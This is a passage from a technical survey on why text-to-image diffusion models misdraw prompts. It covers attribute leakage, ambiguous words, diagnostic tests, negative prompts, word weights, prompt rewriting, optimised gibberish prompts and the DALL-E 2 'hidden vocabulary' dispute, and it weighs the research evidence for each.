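Objects can take on each other's features even when the prompt contains no adjectives. In "a cow and a horse", the horse may get a cow's ears. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,130 human-checked examples of such leaks and a repair for diffusion transformers. The repair finds each object's positions from early attention between image and text, then reduces attention between different objects and strengthens the connection between each object's positions and its own word.

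Papernotes' *DeLeaker*, a third-party summary, gives results for FLUX.1 [dev] on 840 pairs of objects. An automatic evaluation compared each repaired image with the original.

| Repair | Much less leakage | Much more leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 3DIS, which fixes the layout | 29% | 45% |
| Describing each object in the prompt | 36% | 18% |
| DeLeaker | 46% | 13% |
| DeLeaker and descriptions | 54% | 15% |

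The evaluation agrees only moderately with human judgments (a rank correlation of 0.43), so small differences in the table mean little. In a separate evaluation, people judged 68% of the DeLeaker pictures to be improved.

When parts of DeLeaker were used separately, strengthening each object's connection to its own word achieved 90% of the full method's improvement. Blocking attention to the other object's word achieved 54%, and reducing attention between the two objects' image positions achieved 26%. So the horse may get a cow's ears largely because the connection between the horse's region and the word "horse" is too weak. The comparison doesn't show how much leaks directly between image positions, because DeLeaker removes only unusually strong attention there and leaves the rest so that the objects can still interact, for example by hugging.

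Changing the layout is less likely to help if the mistake is already in the text embedding. Kaplan and colleagues compared their remedy for misread words, which encodes the item separately, with RAG-Diffusion, which gives each item a box and confines attention to it. Encoding the item separately worked much better, as expected, because the errors in these prompts were already visible in the item's own vectors.

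### Words with two senses

Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with 17 prompts containing an ambiguous word or phrase. About 80% of the pictures showed both senses, but the team chose prompts that provoked this error, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary prompts. For "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium", 11 of 12 pictures contained both the animal and a baseball bat. More specific wording usually prevented the error, and "a fruit bat" produced only the animal.

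DALL-E 2's weights weren't public, so the team used control prompts to test the cause. All 12 pictures for "a fish and a gold ingot" contained a golden fish, but none of the 12 for "a fish and an ingot" did. Across six such pairs, the unwanted property appeared in 97% of the test pictures and 15% of the controls. In ten other pairs, the name of one object affected another object, as when "a zebra and a street" produced a zebra crossing. For these pairs, the rates were 93% and 7%.

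In one case, the word responsible for the error wasn't in the prompt. The prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced construction cranes as well as a crane-like bird, while "a bird and a construction site" didn't. A word map would be little help with this error because the prompt doesn't contain the word "crane".

White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, looked for the cause inside Stable Diffusion, first by averaging the text embeddings of two prompts, such as "dog" and "lake". Among pairs they selected because the method worked, 41.5% of the images showed both things, 55.2% showed only one and 3.3% showed neither. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead. The image network can therefore draw two separate things from one averaged embedding, at least if they are different enough.

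They then edited the vector for an ambiguous word. For "bat", they wrote matching prompts such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", and used the word's vectors from all three kinds of prompt to estimate a direction for each sense. The edit removes the vector's components along both directions and adds the wanted sense. Suppose the first number in a vector represents the sport, the second the animal, and the third everything else. To choose the animal, the edit might change (3, 1, 5) to (0, 4, 5). The pictures shifted towards the chosen sense without any change to the prompt, for words including "bat", "bass", "crane" and "seal".

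This is good evidence that the word's vector helps determine which sense appears. White and Cotterell also conclude that the vector is a sum of both senses. That fits poorly with their observation that the vectors from ambiguous prompts usually had negative dot products with both sense directions, since a sum should have a positive dot product with each.

Kaplan and colleagues corrected "pool" by encoding it separately, while rescaling attention heads corrected "lavender" without changing the embedding. A picture generated from the ambiguous word's vectors alone can show which repair to try first. If the picture shows the wrong sense, the encoder is the likely source of the error.

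### Separating the information from two words

DiffusionPID, the method of Zawar and colleagues that splits the information from two words into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, can help to diagnose both double meanings and merged objects. At each position, let i₁ and i₂ be the information that each word provides alone, and i₁₂ the information they provide together. Let h₁ and h₂ be the surprisal of each word, the negative logarithm of the probability that BERT assigns to it. The parts are then:

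- redundant: R = min(h₁, h₂) − min(h₁ − i₁, h₂ − i₂)
- unique: U₁ = i₁ − R and U₂ = i₂ − R
- synergistic: S = i₁₂ − R − U₁ − U₂

The invented example below has two cases. Both use the same measurements from the image model, i₁ = 2, i₂ = 1.5 and i₁₂ = 4, and they differ only in the probability BERT assigns to the second word.

| h₁ | h₂ | Redundant | Unique to first | Unique to second | Synergistic |
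|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Changing only BERT's estimate alters every part and makes one negative, so small differences between parts aren't a sound basis for a diagnosis.

Synergy is the useful part for ambiguous words. "Ceramic" and "game" each had high synergy with "bowl", and in both cases the model drew the right kind of bowl. In a prompt about a "mole" among coworkers, "mole" had low synergy with its context, and the model drew the animal.

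Redundancy is the useful part for diagnosing merged objects. A prompt for a cat and an elephant produced a mixture of the two, with high redundancy where their features had merged. A prompt for a pizza and a sandwich produced only one object, with high redundancy across it. Zawar and colleagues conclude that the model treats the two words as having the same meaning. The maps can't establish this because they describe the faulty picture, and either word will help to predict a mixture of cat and elephant, whatever caused it.

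Deleting a word is a more direct test. One picture showed a giraffe with a cow's face, and the map marked "cow" as redundant there. When the team removed "cow" from the prompt, the picture hardly changed. In another, the attention map for "mouse" was strong, but removing that word made little difference, while removing "laptop" changed the picture drastically. The evidence is mostly examples like these, so it doesn't show how often the maps predict what deleting a word will do.

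### How often newer models fail

The failure rates above are for models from 2022 to 2024, often on prompts that researchers wrote to provoke errors. Comparable rates for each kind of error are hard to find for the leading models of late 2026, partly because the old tests no longer work well.

*EPIC* (2026) describes GenEval as largely saturated, meaning many models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. GenEval's automatic checker has also become unreliable on newer pictures. In an audit of 227 pictures GenEval had marked as failures, GPT-5.5 classified dozens as correct.

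GenEval 2 is a harder replacement. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports that it has 800 prompts, 100 for each number of basic elements from three to ten. Longer prompts reveal errors that may not appear with short ones. If a model gets each element right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets every element right in 86% of pictures for three-element prompts but only 60% for ten-element prompts.

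FLUX.2 Klein, a newer open model, gives a rough idea of what has changed. Spingarn and colleagues' GenEval scores for the unaltered model imply that it fails on about 7% of prompts with two objects and 33% of prompts that give two objects different colours. The true rates may be lower, given the problems with the checker. Still, missing objects seem to have become uncommon in short prompts, while misplaced colours remain a problem for this model.

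These figures don't cover GPT Image 2.5 or the other commercial leaders. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) tests commercial systems and classifies their failures, which is the kind of evidence needed. Even with reliable failure rates, the causes would remain unknown because these models' weights are closed.

### Diagnosing one failed prompt

The tests can be combined into a procedure that starts with the cheapest. The table shows which internal tests suit each symptom.

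| Symptom | Test of the encoder | Test of the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or merged object | generate from that object's vectors alone | raise attention to its word in the early steps |
| Attribute on the wrong object | encode each object separately with its own attribute | block the attribute's word at the wrong object |
| Both senses, or the wrong one | generate from the ambiguous word's vectors alone | strengthen the heads that respond to the wanted sense |

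An object in the wrong place calls for tests of the relation word and the heads that respond to it.

Suppose FLUX.1 [dev] draws a red ball for "a red cube and a blue ball". All the results below are invented.

1. **Repeat the prompt with 20 seeds.** Both objects always appear, but the ball is red in 14 pictures. The failure is therefore common, and the symptom is a misplaced attribute. If only one picture had been wrong, a different seed would have been enough.
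2. **Try the failed part alone.** "A blue ball" gives a blue ball in all 20 pictures, so the model can draw one. If it couldn't, the concept itself might be one that the model rarely produces.
3. **Swap the attributes.** "A blue cube and a red ball" gives a blue ball in 13 pictures. The ball takes the cube's colour in both versions, which rules out a simple preference for red balls.
4. **Repair the text embedding.** Encode "a blue ball" separately and put its vectors into the full prompt. With the original seeds, the ball is still red in 13 pictures instead of 14, so the encoder is probably not the main cause.
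5. **Repair the attention.** In the early steps, block attention from the ball's positions to "red". The number of red balls falls to four. As a control, block the same amount of attention from those positions to other tokens. This leaves 13 red balls, so the improvement depends on blocking "red" in particular.
6. **Check the repair on 20 new seeds.** The ball is red in 15 pictures without the repair and five with it, and the cube is still red in all of them.

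With a closed model, only the first three steps are possible, and the practical remedy is to reword the prompt. In this example, the results suggest that attention from the ball's positions to "red" is the main cause, though the five remaining failures may have a different one. In a diffusion transformer, information from "red" can also reach the ball through the cube's image positions or through another text token. The next test would therefore be to reduce attention between the two objects in those five pictures.

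## Choosing and revising the words of a prompt

Rewording the prompt is often the quickest way to fix a failed picture, even when the model's weights are open. Much of the usual advice dates from the models of 2021 and 2022. The best-supported advice is to add detail, if the model is good enough to use it, and to use negative prompts, if the model makes a second pass for guidance. Style phrases made Stable Diffusion's pictures more appealing in 2022, but good tests of them on current models are hard to find.

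### Style phrases

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2022) identifies six kinds of modifier that early users put in their prompts: subject terms, style modifiers, image prompts, quality boosters, repeated terms and "magic terms", which are unrelated words that users add to get a surprising result. Oppenlaender spent three months in late 2021 following users on Twitter and making 885 pictures with VQGAN-CLIP, an early image generator. One quality booster, "trending on ArtStation", refers to a website where artists show their work, and was part of the default prompt in Disco Diffusion, another early tool. The taxonomy does not show whether these modifiers worked.

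The model processes such a phrase in the same way as the rest of the prompt. The phrase probably works because similar ones appeared in the captions of polished digital art in the training data. In models that use CLIP, it also changes the end-of-text vectors, which might explain how a phrase that names no object can change the light and colour of a whole picture.

In *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022) tested Stable Diffusion by adding different sets of keywords to the same plain descriptions. They drew the keywords from the 100 most popular on its Discord server. Crowdworkers compared images from two sets side by side and chose the more attractive group. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combined the two best sets and made a few random changes to produce a new set to test, until the team had compared 56 sets. The table gives average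 ranks, where 56 is the best possible.

| Keywords added | 60 descriptions used in the search | 12 new descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| The 15 most popular | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Best set from the search | 43.6 | 38.0 |

Keywords clearly helped, but the most popular ones were far from the best. The winning set had 13 keywords, including "cinematic", "dramatic lighting" and "trending on artstation". Pavlichenko and Ustalov estimated that "colorful background" was the most important keyword, but they didn't test keywords one at a time. Ranks also don't measure how large the improvement was. The workers judged only how attractive the pictures were, so the keywords may have made the pictures fit their descriptions less well.

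People still add terms like "8k" and "masterpiece" to prompts for models newer than those the habit began with. *Personalized Image Generation from an Author Writing Style* (2025) describes adding such terms to every prompt for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so it has no images without them for comparison. Salvaggio's *The Market in the Model* (2026) also describes the terms as common, but it is a cultural critique, not an experiment.

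These phrases may matter less now. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) explains that developers have trained models such as DALL-E 3 on detailed captions written by another model. These captions describe what the picture shows and are unlikely to mention ArtStation. Phrases that describe something visible, such as "dramatic lighting", should keep more of their effect.

### Word weights

Many Stable Diffusion interfaces let users give a word a numerical weight, for example by writing "(fluffy:1.5)". A program can apply this weight by multiplying either the word's vector in the text embedding or, as Hertz and colleagues did, the word's attention map. The two methods give different results.

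In this invented example, one image position in a U-Net attends to only two tokens. "Fluffy" has a score of 1 and the value (10, 0), and "ball" has a score of 2 and the value (0, 10). The user gives "fluffy" a weight of 2.

| What the program doubles | Attention to "fluffy" | Attention to "ball" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.73 | (2.7, 7.3) |
| The attention map of "fluffy" | 0.54 | 0.73 | (5.4, 7.3) |
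| The vector of "fluffy" | 0.50 | 0.50 | (10, 5) |

Doubling the map happens after the softmax, so it doubles what "fluffy" contributes and leaves the contribution of "ball" unchanged. Doubling the vector doubles both the key and the value. The larger key raises the score of "fluffy" from 1 to 2, which takes attention away from "ball", and the larger value doubles the resulting contribution of "fluffy".

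Scaling up a word's vector can also weaken the word's effect. If the score of "fluffy" is −1, doubling the vector makes the score −2, and the word's contribution falls from 0.47 to 0.36. A higher weight can therefore strengthen a word in the parts of the image it already matched and weaken it elsewhere.

Neither method affects any fluffiness that the encoder has mixed into the vector for "ball" or the end-of-text token. Scaling a word's vector may have less effect than expected in diffusion transformers, because their layers usually normalise their inputs.

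The evidence for word weights is mostly example pictures, such as those from Hertz and colleagues. *PromptCharm* (2024) describes an interface that lets users adjust the model's attention to a keyword and that suggests popular style phrases with similar or contrasting effects.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt lists what the picture should not contain. It takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula:

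ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, c₋) + w · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c₊) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c₋)]

Here c₊ is the embedding of the main prompt and c₋ that of the negative prompt. Guidance pushes the picture away from the negative prompt's prediction instead of the empty prompt's. In the earlier guidance example, with w = 7.5, predictions of 0.26 for the main prompt and 0.20 for the empty one gave 0.65. If a negative prompt replaces the empty one and also predicts 0.26, the difference in the brackets is zero and the result is 0.26. If it predicts 0.30, the result is 0, because guidance now lowers the value instead of raising it.

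Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied the timing of this effect in Stable Diffusion 2, with 30 denoising steps. The attention map for "glasses" settled on a woman's face within the first four steps when the word was in the main prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The network processes the two prompts separately and combines their outputs only by subtraction, so the negative prompt's attention can't settle on the face until the main prompt has begun to produce one in the image.

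The team then measured the ratio of attention on the negative word to attention on a related word in the main prompt, such as "woman", using ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds. The ratio peaked at about step 5 for nouns and levelled off at about step 10 for adjectives.

For more direct evidence, the team switched the negative prompt on at different steps and counted how many steps it took to remove an object. In one example, it took about ten steps when switched on at step 1 and about four when switched on at step 6. When switched on after step 11, it couldn't remove the object.

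Using a negative prompt only at the start can do the opposite of what the user wants. When Ban and colleagues applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for just the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that otherwise had none. They call this reverse activation and explain it in two parts:

- **Induction.** Subtracting glasses from a blank area leaves a glasses-shaped trace, which draws the main prompt's prediction towards glasses. In five pairs of prompts, the negative prompt did shift the main prediction in this direction.
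- **Momentum.** Once the negative prompt is gone, nothing opposes that shift, and it carries on. The evidence is that predictions at neighbouring steps are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.995. This is weaker support, because the latent changes little from one step to the next and similar predictions are to be expected anyway.

Negative prompts applied in early denoising steps can also disturb the layout, so the team tried using them only from step 5 to step 15. They tested this on 1,000 prompts from each of six datasets, with five seeds per prompt. They asked GPT-4V whether the unwanted object was gone, and people also judged some of the images.

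| Negative prompt active | Object removed, according to GPT-4V | Object removed, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 steps | 63.5% | 80.4% |
| Steps 5 to 15 | 54.2% | 65.1% |

The shorter window removes fewer objects but keeps more of the original picture. (The paper's caption seems to swap the two settings, but the ratios it reports fit only this reading.) The shorter window's result was closer to the original in 83% of comparisons judged by GPT-4V and 88% of those judged by people. The full run is therefore the better choice when removing the object matters more than preserving the rest of the picture, and the shorter window is better otherwise.

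Negative prompts need the second pass that guidance makes through the network. Stable Diffusion 3.5 still has this pass, and *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) describes negative prompts as generally effective there. It adds that a stock phrase such as "low quality, blurry" pushes away from poor quality in general, without accounting for the particular picture. *Personalized Image Generation from an Author Writing Style* notes that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium often does well without negative prompts, and that they may have made little difference to its own pictures. Neither paper supports these remarks by measuring how often negative prompts help.

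FLUX.1 [dev] normally can't use a negative prompt. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) notes that the model is guidance-distilled, which means its developers trained it to produce the guided prediction in a single pass. In normal use, there is no empty prompt for a negative prompt to replace. An interface may still show a box for one, so users can check by generating an image with and without the negative prompt from the same seed. If the two images are identical, the negative prompt has no effect.

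### Word order

Order matters when it changes the meaning, and Spingarn and colleagues' contextless embeddings suggest that it matters most in long prompts.

Word order can also determine which tokens' vectors contain a description. With a left-to-right encoder such as CLIP, the vector for "cube" can include information about "red" in "a red cube" but not in "a cube that is red". Putting an adjective before its noun is therefore a sensible precaution, though the end-of-text token can combine the two even when the adjective comes later.

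Less evidence supports the common advice to put the most important words first. Pavlichenko and Ustalov always added their keywords in alphabetical order, so their experiment doesn't test this advice. One firm reason to follow it is that the standard Stable Diffusion pipeline cuts off everything after 77 tokens, so words at the end of a very long prompt may never reach the model.

### Longer prompts and better models

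The best evidence on how people adapt their prompts comes from *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). In December 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture as closely as they could in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, without saying which. They ran every prompt ten times and scored the pictures by their average CLIP similarity to the target.

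People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164, or about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out why, the team also ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows the change in similarity compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
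| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

About half of the improvement came from the better model and half from the better prompts. But the better prompts helped only on the better model, since their gain of 0.0020 on DALL-E 2 could easily be chance. So a prompt that failed on an old model may be worth trying again on a new one, and a prompt tuned to an old model probably doesn't use all of the new one's ability.

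DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap grew with each attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words seem to have been description rather than filler. DALL-E 3 users were also more likely to refine their previous prompt than to start again. The experiment didn't vary length by itself, so it can't show that the added words caused the improvement.

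Less skilled users gained more from the better model, but the gain from adapting prompts didn't differ clearly with skill. The participants were ordinary users learning by trial and error. Repeating the experiment with 2026 models would be useful because they follow long descriptions much better than DALL-E 3 did.

### When a language model rewrites the prompt

An image service may rewrite a user's prompt before passing it to the image model. By default, the DALL-E 3 service that Jahani and colleagues used had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt, usually with more detail, and didn't tell the user. FLUX 1.1 Pro offers a similar feature called prompt upsampling, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture*.

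In the experiment, GPT-4's rewriting of prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (95% interval, 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target picture or slightly changed what the user had asked for. The true loss may be a little larger, because the team could only reduce rewriting in the comparison group, not stop it.

This result applies to people who know exactly what they want. Someone who types "a cat" and hopes for an attractive picture may like the extra detail, but the experiment didn't test that.

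Rewriters have also become more specialised. *PromptEnhancer* describes systems in which a language model repeatedly criticises the picture and revises the prompt, and others in which agents plan, generate and edit. It instead trains a rewriter on detailed scores of the resulting pictures, on the grounds that a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 lacks information about where image models tend to fail. A rewriter trained this way should make fewer harmful changes, but it could still add things the user doesn't want if those additions raise the scores.

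Hidden rewriting also interferes with the simplest way of tracing a word, which is to change it and compare the images. If a user changes "red" to "blue", the rewriter may produce a completely different paragraph, with a new background and new lighting. The images will then differ in many ways unrelated to the colour, even with a fixed seed. Users comparing prompts can avoid this by switching rewriting off or, if the service returns the rewritten text, by editing that text directly. When an object is missing from an image, it is also worth checking whether the rewriter left it out before attributing the omission to the image model.

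### Prompts that look like nonsense

A prompt can work without making sense to people. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, a method that takes a picture and searches for a short prompt that will generate similar pictures. It looks for the tokens whose combined CLIP vector best matches CLIP's vector for the picture.

The difficulty is that tokens are separate items, while the usual optimisation methods need to move in small steps. PEZ solves this by keeping a continuous vector for each token in the background:

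1. Find the real token nearest to each continuous vector.
2. Calculate how the match with the picture would change if the vectors of those real tokens moved slightly.
3. Apply that change to the continuous vectors, and repeat.

Suppose the token "tree" is at 0 on a line, "fire" is at 1, and the continuous vector is at 0.3, so the nearest token is "tree". If each step adds 0.15, the vector moves to 0.45 and then to 0.60, where the nearest token is "fire". A method that returned to the nearest token after every step would go back to 0 each time and never reach "fire".

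Wen and colleagues tested PEZ with Stable Diffusion 2, whose text encoder comes from the same CLIP model. They compared PEZ with CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes a caption and adds keywords from a list of more than 100,000 phrases and artists' names. The table gives the similarity between the original and newly generated pictures, measured with a different CLIP model.

| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS-COCO | Celebrity faces | AI-generated paintings |
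|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |

With eight tokens, PEZ nearly matched a prompt about ten times as long on two of the four sets and beat it on faces. Its prompts mixed real words with fragments and emojis. The prompt for a picture of a campfire under the stars included "milkyway" and "campfire" among the gibberish. Longer prompts matched the original picture better as measured by CLIP, but prompts of about 16 tokens gave the best results in Stable Diffusion.

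This suggests that some of the gibberish exploits quirks of CLIP. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, found more evidence of that in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated pictures from 100 real users' prompts and tried to recover each prompt in seven ways. The optimised prompts had higher CLIP similarity to the pictures than the original prompts did. But pictures generated from these optimised prompts were no closer to the original pictures than those generated from ordinary captions. On kernel inception distance (KID), where lower is better, PEZ's optimised prompts scored 0.048 and captions from BLIP-2 scored 0.049. PRISM, which has a vision-language model repeatedly revise a readable prompt, did best with 0.039.

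For a picture of a goblin, BLIP-2 generated "green troll in a tree with leaves and branches", while the PEZ prompt included "goofy smiling scary creepy". A prompt from another optimiser included "criticalrole", the name of a web series about Dungeons & Dragons, which conveys many associations with fantasy creatures in very little text. That prompt also contained "goog", which has no obvious connection with goblins.

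Newer methods can get good results without nonsensical prompts. *EDITOR* (2025) describes optimising the continuous embedding first and then using a trained model to turn it into readable text, instead of replacing each vector with its nearest token. Still, nonsensical prompts show that a list of fragments can guide Stable Diffusion about as well as a sentence, and that a recovered prompt needn't resemble the one the user wrote.

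### The dispute over DALL-E 2's "hidden vocabulary"

In June 2022, Daras and Dimakis (2022) attracted wide attention with *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, which claimed that the garbled writing DALL-E 2 often put in its pictures could work as a prompt. They asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and then used words from the subtitles as prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer phrase produced bugs and other pests about half the time. Joining the bird and bug phrases with "eating" produced some pictures of birds eating bugs.

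They suggested that the phrases were adversarial examples for CLIP, meaning inputs whose vectors lie close to those of real words such as "bird". They also warned that such phrases could get past a filter that checks prompts for banned words. They acknowledged that the method often failed and that reliable phrases were hard to find.

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied that DALL-E had no secret language, or at least none that anyone had found yet (HotHardware, *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*). Felton (2022) reports in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* that Hilton ran a similar test with talking whales and got "Evve waeles", which looks like a garbled form of "whales". Adding "3D render" to some of the phrases changed what they produced, but he accepted that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds every time.

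That phrase may have an ordinary explanation. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* pointed out that "Apoploe" resembles *Apodidae*, the Latin name for a family of birds. DALL-E 2 splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so a made-up word could share pieces with a real bird name. The article also noted that the model always produces an image, whatever the prompt.

In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) gave Midjourney 130 prompts it was unlikely to recognize, including misspelled words, web addresses, invented names and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Many unrelated prompts produced the same few pictures. The team identified ten of these "default images", including one of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The same pattern appeared in a collection of more than 750,000 pictures made from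 users' own short prompts. When a prompt mixed words the model recognized with words it didn't, the recognized words usually dominated the picture.

Midjourney and DALL-E 2 are different models, so this doesn't explain the birds, but it does show that the original study needed to test many random strings of the same length. If many of those also produce birds, birds are a default and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has no special meaning. If only that phrase does, its tokens are probably associated with birds. Daras and Dimakis didn't report such a test. The dispute is mostly about the word "language", since one phrase that reliably gives birds is good evidence of an association but not of a vocabulary with its own grammar.

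A prompt's words may not affect the image as a person would expect. A meaningless fragment can contribute to the image, as "lic" does for "pelican" in FLUX.1, while a real Tagalog word may produce only a default image. To test whether a model can depict an unusual word, users can generate images from the word alone with several seeds, then do the same with a few made-up words. If the two sets look alike, it helps to replace the word with a description of its meaning.
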